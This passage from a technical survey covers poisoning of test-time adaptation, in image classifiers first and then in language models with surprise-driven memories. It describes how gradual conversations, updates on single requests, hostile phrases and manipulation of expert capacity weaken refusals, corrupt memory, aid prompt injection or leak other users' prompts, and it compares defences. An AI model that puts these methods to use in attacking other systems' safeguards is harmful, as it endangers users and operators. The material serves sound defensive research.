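| Filter, augmentation and weight averaging | 20.2% | 19.8% |
| All of these and random restoration | 20.4% | 20.3% |
| Random restoration alone | 29.7% | 50.7% |

The filter kept only images with an entropy below $0.05\log K$, where $K$ is the number of labels. With ten labels, the classifier has to give its top label a probability of roughly 98% before it learns from an image. The filter halved the error under high-entropy poison but did little against poisoned images that the classifier confidently mislabelled. Those images still left it less accurate than a classifier that didn't adapt. Nguyen and colleagues' poisoned images, which had lower entropy than benign ones, would also pass such a filter.

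Augmentation made the largest difference to BLE. The classifier makes altered copies of each image, as CoTTA does, and learns to give them the same prediction as the original. Su and colleagues suggest that the alterations disrupt the attacker's carefully chosen pixel changes. They also describe weight averaging as very effective, but they added it after augmentation, when only about four points of error were left to remove under BLE and almost none under NHE, so the table doesn't show how well it would have worked alone.

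Unlike restoration, averaging only delays a lasting change to the weights. The delay gives benign images time to undo the change, but it protects less against an attacker who keeps sending poisoned images.

Random restoration instead returns each weight to its original value with probability $p=0.01$ at every step. Suppose the poison pushes a weight by $\delta$ per step in a constant direction. Its expected displacement $D_t$ follows

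$$D_{t+1}=(1-p)(D_t+\delta)$$

and settles at $\delta(1-p)/p=99\delta$. Continued poisoning can't push the weight further than that on average, and half of the displacement disappears within 69 steps after the attack stops. The classifier forgets useful adaptation at the same rate. A limit of 99 steps' worth of damage is also generous, which may be why restoration alone still left an error of 50.7% under NHE.

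### When the attacker expects augmentation

In Su and colleagues' test, the combined protections kept the error within about half a point of unattacked Tent's. Their attacker partly accounts for the defence by training a surrogate on the service's answers as the service adapts. But the search for poisoned images, as they describe it, doesn't include the random augmentations that the defended classifier applies.

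Nguyen and colleagues attacked CoTTA, which combines augmentation, averaging and restoration. At first, only about 13% of triggered images received the attacker's chosen label. When they also blurred, cropped and flipped the poisoned images, the rate rose to about 41% for both triggers. They did not try to model CoTTA's averaging, so a better-informed attacker might succeed more often.

They attribute the recovery to more consistent gradients, which build up in the averaged weights instead of cancelling out. But their search holds the weights fixed and works through the shared batch statistics, so another explanation may fit better. CoTTA's augmentation could have disrupted the original pixel changes, and the augmented poison may have survived it better. The experiment tested CoTTA as a whole, so it doesn't isolate the effect of weight averaging.

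Augmentation can help an attacker who changes no pixels, as it did in Hoang and colleagues' tests of RIP. An operator who adds augmentation to stop crafted poison may therefore make an attack like RIP easier.

### Withholding information and removing triggers

A service that returned only the most likely label would block Su and colleagues' surrogate without reducing accuracy. The attacker would then have to craft the poison on the initial model. On CIFAR-10-C, poison crafted that way did much less damage to EATA and somewhat less to SAR, but it could still raise Tent's error to 63.0%. Su and colleagues didn't propose this as a defence, and an attacker might learn to build a useful surrogate from labels alone.

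An operator could try to stop triggered attacks by removing the trigger from the victim's image before the model classifies it. Nguyen and colleagues tested Februus, a 2020 defence that takes this approach, and it reduced the patch trigger's success rate from 79–93% to 51–66%. Even if it removed every trigger, the poisoned images would remain in the batch and still cause errors on images without a trigger.

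### Limits that don't depend on the poison

An operator can defend against poisoning without predicting what the attacker will send by limiting what any image can affect. Placing each user's images in a separate batch stops them from affecting other users' predictions through the batch statistics. Using a network that normalises each image by itself does the same. Separate batches disadvantage people who submit only a few images, because small batches give unreliable BN statistics.

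Attacks that work through weight updates need a separate limit. If the operator restores the original weights after every $k$ batches, a poisoned batch can affect at most the next $k-1$. With $k=1$, no adaptation carries over to later batches, whether harmful or useful. A larger $k$ keeps more of the benefit of adapting, but it also lets an attack made just after a reset affect more batches. Su and colleagues' comparison of defences doesn't include complete resets, so it doesn't show which $k$ is best. Keeping a separate copy of the adapted weights for each user would avoid having to choose $k$, but it would use more memory and stop the classifier from learning from other users' images.

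The table compares the tested defences. Errors and success rates are for CIFAR-10-C unless otherwise noted. The rows come from different experiments, so they don't form a ranking.

| Defence | Route covered | Cost in accuracy without an attack | Strongest attack tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended statistics with the last layers fixed | Statistics | About 2 points on ImageNet-C | DIA, 20 of 200 images: about half succeed on ImageNet-C |
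| Adversarially trained network | Statistics | Still gains from TeBN on ImageNet-C | DIA, 32 of 200: over 70% success on ImageNet-C |
| Moving average of statistics | Statistics | Adapts more slowly to a new shift | Indiscriminate attack on every batch, 40 of 200: 28.8% error |
| MedBN | Statistics | 0.3 points, 2.9 on ImageNet-C | DIA, 80 of 200: 38% success; triggered attack, half the batch: 72–84% |
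| MedBN with MAD | Statistics | 3.5 points, 18.5 on ImageNet-C | DIA, 40 of 200: 2.9% success |
| Entropy filter | Weights | Not measured separately | BLE, half the stream: 46.2% error |
| Filter with sharpness-aware updates (SAR) | Weights | None compared with Tent | NHE, half the stream: 56.1% error on CIFAR-100-C |
| Random restoration | Weights | Forgets useful adaptation | NHE, half the stream: 50.7% error |
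| Filter, augmentation and weight averaging | Weights | Not measured separately | BLE, half the stream: 20.2% error |
| CoTTA | Weights | None compared with Tent | Triggered attack with augmented poison: 41% success |
| Trigger removal (Februus) | Neither; cleans the victim's image | Not measured | Triggered attack, patch: 51–66% success |

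## How does a language model write surprising tokens into its memory?

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Most language models are transformers, whose attention layers store information about every earlier token and search all of it for each new one. This gives accurate recall, but the work per token grows with the length of the text. Some newer designs compress what the model has read into a fixed-size memory, a small network that the model keeps training while it reads. In a surprise-driven memory, inputs that the memory predicted badly cause larger changes.

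This resembles the weight route in image classifiers, because the changed parameters affect how the model processes later inputs. Yu Sun, who led the work on the rotation task for images, also applied the idea to text. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaced a transformer's attention with "TTT layers", which update their memory by taking a gradient step on the text they process. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) extended the update rule and called the gradient "surprise".

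### Keys, values and the inner loss

Inside the model, each token is a vector $x_t$. Two matrices turn it into a key and a value:

$$k_t=x_tW_K,\qquad v_t=x_tW_V$$

The key works like an address, and the value is what the memory $M$ should return when it receives that key. The inner loss measures how far the memory is from doing so:

$$\ell(M;x_t)=\lVert M(k_t)-v_t\rVert^2$$

To read from the memory, the model computes a third vector, the query $q_t=x_tW_Q$, and uses the output $M(q_t)$. Reading changes nothing.

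The loss is called "inner" because one learning process sits inside another. In the outer loop, developers train the whole model, including the matrices that produce keys and values, to predict text before release. In the inner loop, which runs during use, those matrices stay fixed and only the memory's weights change. The outer loop therefore determines what the memory will learn to store.

The key and the value come from the same token. A token is surprising when the memory returns the wrong value for its key, which is different from being an improbable next word. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni (2025) blur this difference in *Titans + MIRAS*, a Google blog post, with the example of a memory that predicts an animal word and then receives "cat". The two kinds of surprise can coincide because a token's vector in the deeper layers already reflects the words before it. But an ordinary word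 can also produce a large inner loss if the memory has stored nothing useful for its key. *SR-TTT Does Not Learn Retrieval* (2026), a correction to earlier work on surprise-based storage, found that this measure of surprise depends partly on a token's position in the text, because the memory needs a warm-up period.

### The update rule

For each token, Titans computes $g_t$, the gradient of the inner loss with respect to the memory's weights. It uses this to work out a change $S_t$:

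$$S_t=\eta_t\,S_{t-1}-\theta_t\,g_t$$

It then adds the change to the memory:

$$M_t=S_t+(1-\alpha_t)\,M_{t-1}$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the step size. The momentum term $\eta_tS_{t-1}$ carries part of the previous change into the next one. The forgetting factor $1-\alpha_t$ shrinks everything already in the memory and clears it completely when $\alpha_t=1$.

The model calculates all three coefficients from the current token, using parameters it learned in the outer loop, so a large gradient doesn't guarantee a large write. Sun and colleagues use no momentum or forgetting in their TTT layers, but they also compute the step size from the token and point out that it can act as a gate. When the step size is close to zero, even a very surprising token barely changes the memory.

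### A worked example

The simplest memory is a single matrix $W$ that returns $Wk$. If the loss is one half of the squared error, as in Kim and Kothari (2026), in *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models*, the gradient is

$$\nabla_W\,\tfrac12\lVert Wk-v\rVert^2=(Wk-v)\,k^{\top}$$

Titans rescales its keys to length 1. For a key of that length, the size of this gradient equals the size of the error. With a step size of 0.1 and no momentum or forgetting, an error of 1 writes a change of 0.1, and an error of 10 writes a change of 1.0. Both writes reduce the error for that key by a tenth, from 1 to 0.9 and from 10 to 9. Titans leaves out the factor of one half, which would double both writes at the same step size.

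The write also changes what other queries return, in proportion to their inner product with the key. A query at a right angle to the key gets the same answer as before. If the inner product is 0.5, the answer changes by half as much as it does for the key itself.

The entropy gradient in Tent falls to zero when a prediction is as uncertain as possible, but here the gradient grows with the error and has no upper limit. In a memory with several layers, the gradient is no longer exactly proportional to the error, because it also depends on how strongly the output responds to each weight. A variant called YAAD limits this growth with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. If the switch came at an error of 1, both writes in the example would be 0.1. Behrouz and colleagues designed YAAD to keep a single typo in a long document from causing an outsized change.

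With momentum, one surprising token can change the memory by much more than its first write does. If $\eta_t$ stays at 0.9 and the following tokens produce no gradient, a first write of 1.0 is followed by writes of 0.9, 0.81 and so on, with the total approaching 10. The term that momentum carries over contains only earlier gradients, so it mostly reinforces what earlier tokens wrote, although the blog post describes momentum as a way to capture later tokens that are relevant but not surprising themselves.

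These models also process tokens in groups for speed. TTT layers compute gradients for 16 tokens at a time, all using the memory as it was before the group. Suppose the same token arrives 16 times with an error of 10. Processed one at a time, the repeats would shrink the error to about 1.9, with each write smaller than the last. In a single group, all 16 writes are the full 1.0, so the memory overshoots to an error of 6 in the opposite direction. A learned step size can reduce this overshooting but doesn't rule it out.

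Some memories that look similar aren't driven by surprise. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses part of an existing transformer as the memory and trains it with a loss that falls as the inner product of output and target grows. Each write is the step size times the target times the key, so it doesn't depend on the memory's current output. The rule in the worked example stops writing once the memory returns the right value, but this one still writes as much as it did the first time.

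### Choosing surprising inputs with a threshold

Titans and TTT layers update their memory at every token, by an amount that depends on the token's gradient. TLM, the method in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), instead decides whether to learn from each whole input, such as a user's question. It measures surprise by perplexity, the exponential of the average of $-\log p$ over the input's tokens. A perplexity of 20 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

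TLM minimises $S(x)\,P(x)$, where $P(x)$ is the input's perplexity and

$$S(x)=\begin{cases}0.1\,\dfrac{P(x)}{P_0} & \text{if } P(x)>P_0\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad P_0=e^3\approx 20.1$$

An input with a perplexity of 19 has no effect, while one with a perplexity of 40 gets a weight of about 0.2. The loss is the perplexity itself, not its logarithm, so doubling the perplexity quadruples the weight on the gradient of the log-probability. The optimiser, Adam, partly offsets this by rescaling each step according to the size of recent gradients.

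TLM freezes the original model and trains a LoRA adapter instead of writing to a separate memory. The adapter consists of pairs of small matrices whose products are added to the frozen weights. Hu and colleagues justify learning from questions alone with the inner product of the gradient for a question and the gradient for its answer, which was non-negative in 98.75% of the 400 batches they checked. The same inner product, taken between the gradients for two images, determines whether an update on one helps or harms the other.

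The threshold contributed little in the main tests. It excluded fewer than 5% of 5,000 inputs. On geography questions, it raised the score of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, measured by overlap with a reference answer, only from 0.319 to 0.321. The unadapted model scored 0.245, so nearly all of the gain came from lowering perplexity rather than from selecting inputs. The threshold saved more computation in the online version, which updates once every 100 inputs. Only 1,514 inputs required a gradient there, because many had become easier for the model as it adapted.

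Hu and colleagues also tried two methods from image classification on the same questions. Tent cut the score to 0.078 and EATA cut it to 0.208, so lowering entropy, which often helps image classifiers, made this language model worse.

### Training on the next token during use

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model, TTT-E2E, that updates its memory without keys and values. It continues ordinary language-model training on the text it is given. It predicts each token, compares the prediction with the token that follows, and takes one gradient step for each group of about 1,000 tokens. An attention window of about 8,000 tokens keeps recent text available until the model has trained on it. When the model is writing, it also trains on its own output once that output fills a group.

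The update changes only the last quarter of the network's blocks. Each of these blocks has two multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are small networks that process one token at a time. One MLP changes during use, and the other stays fixed to preserve what the model learned in training. Developers choose the starting weights by simulating these updates during training and minimising the prediction loss throughout the simulation.

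Here surprise does mean an improbable next token, but its effect is limited. The loss is $-\log p$, and its slope with respect to the correct token's score has size $1-p$, which can't exceed 1. The slope is 0.5 for a token with probability 0.5 and 0.999 for one with probability 0.001, so the rarer token has about twice the slope, although its loss is about ten times as large. Averaging over the group further reduces each token's contribution.

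The weights retain general patterns much better than exact details. With three billion parameters, TTT-E2E predicted the text of long books slightly better than a transformer with full attention, and ran 2.7 times as fast on texts of 128,000 tokens. But when Tandon and colleagues hid a passkey in a text of that length, TTT-E2E retrieved it in 6% of trials, while the transformer retrieved it in 99%.

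Later work combines these approaches. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) keeps a memory inside a layer but uses that layer's vector for the next position as the training target. This borrows the next-token idea without training on the model's final prediction. *Select-TTT* (2026) writes to memory selectively, depending on the query.

### When the memory resets, and who shares it

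Most of these papers define memory for a single sequence, meaning one continuous stretch of text, rather than as something a service accumulates across all its users. TTT layers and TTT-E2E start every sequence from the same trained weights, and any changes apply only to that sequence. Feng and colleagues restore the original weights at document boundaries so that information doesn't leak between independent sequences.

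The description of the Titans architecture specifies how the memory changes from token to token, but not when a service should reset it or whether users may share one. The forgetting factor could clear the memory when the subject changes, but whether it does depends on what the model learned in training. The blog post mentions "permanent storage", which the update rule doesn't support. With $\alpha_t$ at 0.01, half of any stored change would be gone after 69 tokens. The starting weights would shrink at the same rate, whereas random restoration in CoTTA returns weights to their original values.

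TLM is the exception, because its algorithm creates one adapter before the first input and never resets it. Changes to the adapter therefore affect every later input, as with Tent.

| Design | What changes during use | Reset in the paper | Shared in the paper | What an operator could choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT layers | Small network in each TTT layer | At each new sequence | Starting weights only | Keep the memory for a user's next conversation |
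| Titans | Memory module | No rule between sequences | Not specified | Reset per conversation, or keep one memory per user or for everyone |
| TLM | LoRA adapter | None | All inputs in the stream | One adapter per user, or regular resets |
| TTT-E2E | One MLP in each of the last quarter of blocks | At each new sequence | Starting weights only | Save the weights between conversations |

Keeping a separate memory for each conversation takes up space. In the 760-million-parameter version of TTT-E2E, 88 million parameters change, which is about 176 megabytes per conversation at two bytes each. An operator might want to share one copy between conversations to save space, although none of the sequence-based papers proposes this. Even if the memory is reset for every conversation, a sequence can contain text by several people, such as a user's question and a web page the model has fetched.

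A fact can also disappear long before any reset, because later text overwrites it. Kim and Kothari gave models extra training on questions about facts that had appeared at least 4,096 tokens earlier. After this training, one model with a nonlinear memory scored 31.1% on a test of reasoning over long texts, compared with 25.6% after extra training on the same stories without questions. They do not establish how much of the gain came from the delay and how much from general practice at answering questions.

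### What is in use

A publicly hosted model already uses a simpler, linear relative of these memories. When the memory is a single matrix, the key-value update becomes the delta rule from the worked example, which changes the memory based on how wrong it was. Gated DeltaNet adds forgetting to this rule. According to its model card, Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters, uses Gated DeltaNet in 45 of its 60 layers. Hugging Face's post about the release, *Qwen3.5*, gives the hosted version's name as Qwen3.5-Plus.

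There is less evidence that products use the more elaborate designs. *Titans Revisited* (2025) had to rebuild Titans because the original paper included no code and left several design choices unclear. In *The sleep framework* (Google Research, October 2026), two of the Titans researchers still described language models as largely static once deployed.

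## Which image results carry over to these language models?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an attack on Titans, TTT layers or TTT-E2E, so we can only infer from how they work whether the image results carry over to them. But in 2026 researchers attacked two closely related kinds of model: language models that train on what users type, and models with a fixed-size memory that changes by a simpler rule.

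### A chat service that learns from each question

The most direct test is in *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (2026), for which Feng, Qu and colleagues built a chat service around TLM's update rule. After answering a question, the model takes one gradient step on its LoRA adapter to predict that question better. The adapter lasts until the conversation ends. The attacker is an ordinary user who can only type questions and wants to jailbreak the model, which means getting it to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse.

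Each test conversation had 12 questions that moved gradually towards one of 100 harmful requests. The service trained on the first 11 and answered the last without training on it. A frozen copy of the model received the same 12 questions for comparison. Another language model scored each final answer from 1 to 10, and a score of at least 7 counted as a success. The table shows the share of requests that succeeded with a single answer, and the share for which at least one of ten randomly sampled answers succeeded.

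| Model | Single answer, frozen | Single answer, updating | Ten answers, frozen | Ten answers, updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 72% | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 63% | 69% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 31% | 20% | 51% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13% | 23% | 19% | 43% |

The updates raised compliance by 13 points on average with a single answer and by 22 with ten. The two Qwen models complied with at least half of the requests even when frozen, so most of their compliance came from the conversation.

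An updating model also writes different replies, which stay in the conversation and could influence the final answer. To separate this effect from that of the changed weights, Feng, Qu and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the final request with no conversation before it. Success rose from 1% with the original adapter to 8% with the poisoned one. With ten answers, it rose from 5% to 35%. Only the adapter differed, so this is direct evidence that poisoning can act through a language model's weights.

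The effect was narrow, however. When Feng, Qu and colleagues tested each poisoned adapter on the final requests of the other 99 conversations, 2.1% of those requests succeeded with a single answer, compared with 1% for the original adapter. By contrast, the images that Cong and colleagues crafted lowered a classifier's accuracy in general.

The inner product that governs poisoned image updates helps explain this, because an update makes an answer more likely only when the update points in broadly the same direction as that answer's gradient. Feng, Qu and colleagues checked this by letting the service answer the attacker's questions but train on other text. Most of the gain disappeared whether the service trained on harmless questions on the same topic, harmful questions on another topic or unrelated instructions.

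Poisoning wasn't always the strongest attack. Feng, Qu and colleagues also tried a conversation that contains nothing harmful until the last turn. This second attack succeeded in 40% of single answers against the frozen Gemma model and 30% against the updating one, while poisoning succeeded in 23% against the updating model. Switching off the updates would therefore remove Gemma's weakness to poisoning but leave a larger weakness to the second attack.

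### Updates that last for one answer

Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, studied a service that trains on a single request, answers it and then restores the original weights. They used 50 harmful requests and sampled ten answers to each. Training only on the request raised the average share of requests with at least one harmful answer from 4% to 17%.

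That increase was less steady in individual models than on average. Gemma 7B went from 10% to 18% after one training step but fell to 6% after two. Each request counts for two percentage points, so some of these changes amount to only a few requests. The two largest models barely changed. Qwen3 32B never exceeded its original 2%, and Llama 3 70B rose from 4% to 8% at most. Feng, Qu and colleagues tested only small models, so their results may not hold for larger ones either.

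When the attacker could also supply example answers for the model to train on, the average reached 95%, and the large models were vulnerable too. An attacker can't do this to a service that trains only on questions, but TTT-E2E trains on all the text it reads, including any answers, so the 17% figure may understate its risk.

### Erasing a recurrent memory

Mamba is a language model with a fixed-size memory that needs no gradient. In each layer, it updates a state $h$ for every token $x_t$:

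$$h_t=\bar A_t\,h_{t-1}+\bar B_t\,x_t$$

$\bar A_t$ controls how much of the old state is kept, and $\bar B_t$ controls how much of the new token is added. Both depend on the new token. If every token in a short text multiplies the old state by at most $\rho<1$, at most $\rho^L$ of that state remains after $L$ tokens. With $\rho=0.5$, six tokens leave at most 1.6%.

Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, tested whether ordinary phrases can poison a model's hidden state. They gave Mamba the abstract of a scientific paper, then a short hostile phrase, then six other abstracts, and finally true-or-false questions about the first abstract. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Mamba's score fell from 0.242 without a hostile phrase to an average of 0.091 over seven such phrases.

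Mamba wasn't good at the task to begin with. Its accuracy fell from about 62% to 55%, where guessing would get 50%, and Le Mercier and colleagues report this as a 62% drop. Five of the seven phrases had a statistically significant effect. SmolLM3, a transformer of similar size, scored at least 0.98 with every phrase, which suggests that being able to look back at the original tokens protects a model.

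The seven phrases didn't affect the recall of Jamba, a 52-billion-parameter model that combines Mamba layers with attention. But similar phrases did make Jamba more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a document contains instructions to the model that the user never intended. Adding the phrases before the injected instruction raised the attack's success score from 0.49 to 0.74. The score also rose from 0.40 to 0.51 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama transformer, which has no Mamba layers, so memory damage probably accounts for only part of Jamba's increase.

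Titans has a comparable weak point, because it calculates its forgetting factor from the current token. A text that drove this factor towards zero would erase the memory's contents, even if none of the text's tokens were surprising. This is an inference from the update rule, and a trained Titans model may not produce factors close enough to zero. Attention could still recover text within its window, but not earlier text.

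### Users in the same batch

The first image attack worked because BN layers pool their statistics over a batch. Transformers normalise each token using only its own features, so the attack has no shared statistics to exploit. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) states the general rule that, without expert layers, one input in a batch cannot affect the computation for another. The batch-wide number compression that Küchler and colleagues found in some public models is an exception.

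Expert layers are the other exception. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of its layers with a set of smaller networks, the experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Some designs limit how many tokens an expert may process:

$$\text{capacity}=\text{round}\!\left(\frac{k\,C\,N}{n}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch, $n$ the number of experts, $k$ the number of experts per token, and $C$ a margin the operator chooses. Once an expert is full, further tokens skip it or go to another expert. One user's tokens can therefore change how the model processes another user's.

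*Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) demonstrated this on Mixtral, which has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. The batch held eight prompts of 12 tokens each, and the victim's prompt asked for 1+1. The attacker wrote the other seven prompts, put the victim's prompt last in the batch and could see the model's output probabilities. With a capacity of 38 tokens, the attack changed the model's most likely answer from 2 to 1.

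The answer was easy to change because the model had given 2 a probability of only 26% and 1 about 20%. The attack failed when each expert could take half of the batch. Mixtral normally has no capacity limit, so Hayes and colleagues had to add one to make the attack possible.

Yona and colleagues later used expert capacity to read another user's prompt, a danger that the image attacks don't pose. They studied expert-choice routing, in which each expert picks the tokens it scores highest from the whole batch. The attacker guesses the next character of the secret and checks whether the guess competes with the secret for an expert's last free place. The attack recovered 996 of 1,000 short messages, each a common English word. But the researchers used only the first two layers of Mixtral, changed its routing, and assumed an attacker who knows the weights and can put the victim's text into batch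 after batch.

Current open models mostly avoid this problem. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model chooses each token's experts using that token's own scores plus a correction for each expert that was fixed in training, and it drops no tokens during inference. *Rethinking Sparse Mixture of Experts from a Unified Perspective* (2025) confirms that this kind of routing depends only on the token's own scores. One user's tokens therefore can't change another user's answer under such routing.

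Attackers can still slow the model down. Operators often spread the experts over several processors, and each layer waits for the busiest one. *RepetitionCurse* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes prompts whose tokens nearly all go to the same few experts. If eight processors hold one expert each and every token uses the same two, those two processors do four times their fair share of the work.

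In tests on 13 models with eight processors, the wait for the first token grew by 20% to 148% when every prompt in the batch was an attack, and by 7% to 65% when half were attacks and the rest came from ordinary users. Huang and colleagues also examined 139 published model configurations and concluded that nearly all were susceptible.

*Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) proposes reducing these delays with capacity limits during use. Dropping 12% of the overloaded tokens made one version of Mixtral 85% faster. But if an operator applied such a limit to batches of mixed users, one user's tokens could again displace another's.

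### How far a poisoned write reaches

A write to a surprise-driven memory can damage facts other than the one it concerns. *One Token, Many Lessons* (2026) explains why for a single-matrix memory: different associations share the same entries. As a rough estimate, two random keys of length 1 with 128 components typically have an inner product of magnitude about 0.09, so a poisoned write would disturb an unrelated fact about 9% as much as the fact stored under its own key. If the writes point in random directions, their effects partly cancel, and about 128 of them are needed to disturb the unrelated fact as much as one direct write would. An attacker who could predict the victim's key would need far fewer. Trained keys aren't random, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

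This damage reaches another person only if the memory persists after the conversation or is shared by several users. If the memory resets for each sequence, as in TTT layers and TTT-E2E, an attacker can reach it only through text that the user didn't write, such as a web page.

Hostile web pages are also a problem for ordinary transformers, but a compressed memory makes the damage harder to undo. If an operator discovers that a page was malicious, they can rerun a transformer on the conversation without that page. With a compressed memory, they can do this only if they still have the full text or a copy of the memory from before the page, and compression is meant to avoid keeping everything.

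No experiment has measured poisoning between users through a shared test-time memory. The nearest evidence is from *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), which simulated periodic retraining on users' ratings. The attacker steers a model into stating a falsehood and then rates the answer highly. When 200 of the 2,000 ratings were of this kind, a seven-billion-parameter model chose an invented claim over the truth on 51% to 65% of two-option questions, up from 5%.

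On open-ended questions, the model mostly went back to its original answers. It repeated the invented claims in 16% of answers only when 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were poisoned. The attack barely changed scores on a general knowledge test, so an operator who watched only overall accuracy would have missed it.

Hillel and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share. In a test with false financial news, 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones still led the model to choose the false claim 73% of the time, up from 34%. The researchers suggest that ordinary ratings push the weights in unrelated directions and so don't cancel the effect of the poisoned ones. Attacks through batch statistics, by contrast, depend on the share. Adding more users to a shared memory might therefore not be enough to make it safe.

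One result suggests that poisoning would do limited damage to Titans. In the reimplementation described in *Titans Revisited*, updating the memory while the rest of the model stayed frozen wasn't enough for useful learning at test time. This is only weakly reassuring, because a memory that can't help the model learn a new task might still return a wrong fact.

### Surprise is not uncertainty

Several image methods skip inputs whose predictions have high entropy. Surprise-driven methods seem to do the opposite, since they learn most from what the model predicted worst. But entropy measures how uncertain the prediction is before the next token is known, while surprise measures how wrong the prediction was.

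The benefit of entropy filters in Su and colleagues' image tests doesn't carry over to these language models, because a token can be very surprising even when the model's prediction has low entropy. Suppose a model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 99%, 0.9% and 0.1%. The entropy is only about 0.06, but if the third token arrives, the surprise is $-\log 0.001\approx 6.9$. An entropy filter would let the model learn from this token, and a surprise-driven rule would give it a large weight.

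Feng, Qu and colleagues found that TLM's threshold does little to stop an attack. With the threshold at its usual setting, the service skipped at most 2% of the attacker's questions. Removing the threshold changed the attack's success rates by no more than four points.

This experiment doesn't show that weighting by surprise is harmless, because it has no version without such weighting for comparison. Both threshold settings gave more weight to more surprising questions. In TLM's formula, changing the threshold multiplies the weight of every selected question by the same constant, which the optimiser largely cancels.

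Surprise does limit attacks that rely on repetition. In the second type of conversation that Feng, Qu and colleagues tried, the attacker gave nearly the same instruction several times. The median log-perplexity fell from 3.1–3.9 at the second turn to 1.5–2.0 at the fourth, well below TLM's usual threshold of 3. Similarly, once a key-value memory returns the right value for a key, the gradient vanishes. An attacker therefore has to keep supplying text that the model can't yet predict.

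### Who supplies the target

Tent and RPL train on the classifier's own guess, so the attacker has to make the guess wrong. TLM and TTT-E2E train on the incoming tokens, so whoever writes the text also chooses the training target, which makes the attack easier. Titans and TTT layers give the attacker less control. They use fixed matrices to calculate both the key and the value from the same token, so the attacker can't freely choose which value goes with which key.

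Image classifiers can collapse when they train on their own wrong predictions, which reinforces the errors. A memory that learns from varied, supplied text also avoids this loop, because it keeps receiving targets it didn't produce. This is an inference, and TTT-E2E is an exception because it also trains on its own output.

The image result carries over to language models that do supply their own target. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model answers each question many times and trains towards its most common answer. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) applied this to competition mathematics, with 64 votes per question, and mixed in six jailbreak prompts for every ten maths questions. They used five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of jailbreak prompts.

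The training strengthened whatever each model already tended to do. Qwen 1.5B's rate of harmful answers fell from 36% to 2% on a set of prompts it had mostly refused before, and rose from 82% to 94% on another set that had usually drawn harmful answers.

In every case, accuracy in maths was 1.5 to 14 points lower than after training on the maths questions alone. In eight of the 15 combinations of model and prompt set, the model ended up less accurate than before any training. The smallest Llama model often gave the same stock reply, with the answer 0, to different problems, much as the classifier came to label almost every animal a deer.

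When Khattar and colleagues mixed in ordinary, harmless instructions instead of jailbreaks, the three models whose results they show also became more willing to give harmful answers, and the maths gains shrank again. As with image classifiers, this kind of damage doesn't require an attacker.

A weaker loop exists even when the model never trains on its own words, because the poisoned weights change its replies and those replies influence its next answer. In the chat experiment, Feng, Qu and colleagues gave the original, unpoisoned model the replies that the updating Qwen3-8B had written. The original model's success rate with ten answers rose from 67% to 80%.

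### Searching over words instead of pixels

DIA's search method doesn't carry over directly to language models, though attackers can replace it. The method follows a gradient in small steps, which text doesn't allow because tokens are discrete. Text also has no exact counterpart to the limits that keep pixel changes barely visible.

The published attacks on language models use either trial and error or readable text. Hayes and colleagues swapped tokens at random and kept the changes that helped. They call this method extremely inefficient and expect gradient-guided searches to do better. Feng, Qu and colleagues had another language model write the questions in advance.

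Le Mercier and colleagues compared handwritten phrases with texts found by an automatic search. The search found texts that were very effective at overwriting the state in Mamba's first layer, but most of them damaged recall less than the handwritten phrases did. When the search targeted a layer in the middle of the network, its best text did more damage than six of the seven handwritten phrases. At least in this test, an attacker without access to the model can thus do nearly as well as one with access.

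Searching for poisoning text often produces nonsense, which an operator might filter out because no user would write it. But a surprise-driven memory is likely to change more in response to nonsense than to ordinary prose, so the filter would have to act before the text reaches the memory.

### Resets, averages and monitors

Resets carry over most clearly. If the service discards the adapter after each conversation, poison in it can't reach other users. Resets don't protect the conversation itself, though. Antonelli and colleagues show that training on one request can weaken a model's refusals even if the service restores the weights right after the answer.

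*TAME* (2026), a defence for models that link images to text, offers some evidence on how often to reset. The method adapts a set of input vectors to each image. On images altered to fool the model, the paper reports accuracy of 61.7% with a reset after every image, 62.8% with a reset after every 32, and 0.14% with no resets. An older method showed the same pattern. However, the images weren't made to poison later predictions, and nobody has run the same comparison on a language model's memory.

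The forgetting factor that Behrouz and colleagues gave Titans partly resembles random restoration in CoTTA, but hostile text can influence how long its own traces last. Averaging the memory over time should dilute a single poisoned write, as it does in image classifiers. It would equally dilute a fact that the user mentioned once and wanted the model to remember. No published test has measured this trade-off.

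Monitoring the weights has worked less well than checking the text. Antonelli and colleagues proposed measuring how predictable a fixed set of harmful answers becomes after an update. If $D_i$ is the fall in perplexity for answer $i$, their detector raises an alarm when

$$d=\frac{\text{mean}(D_i)}{\text{standard deviation}(D_i)}$$

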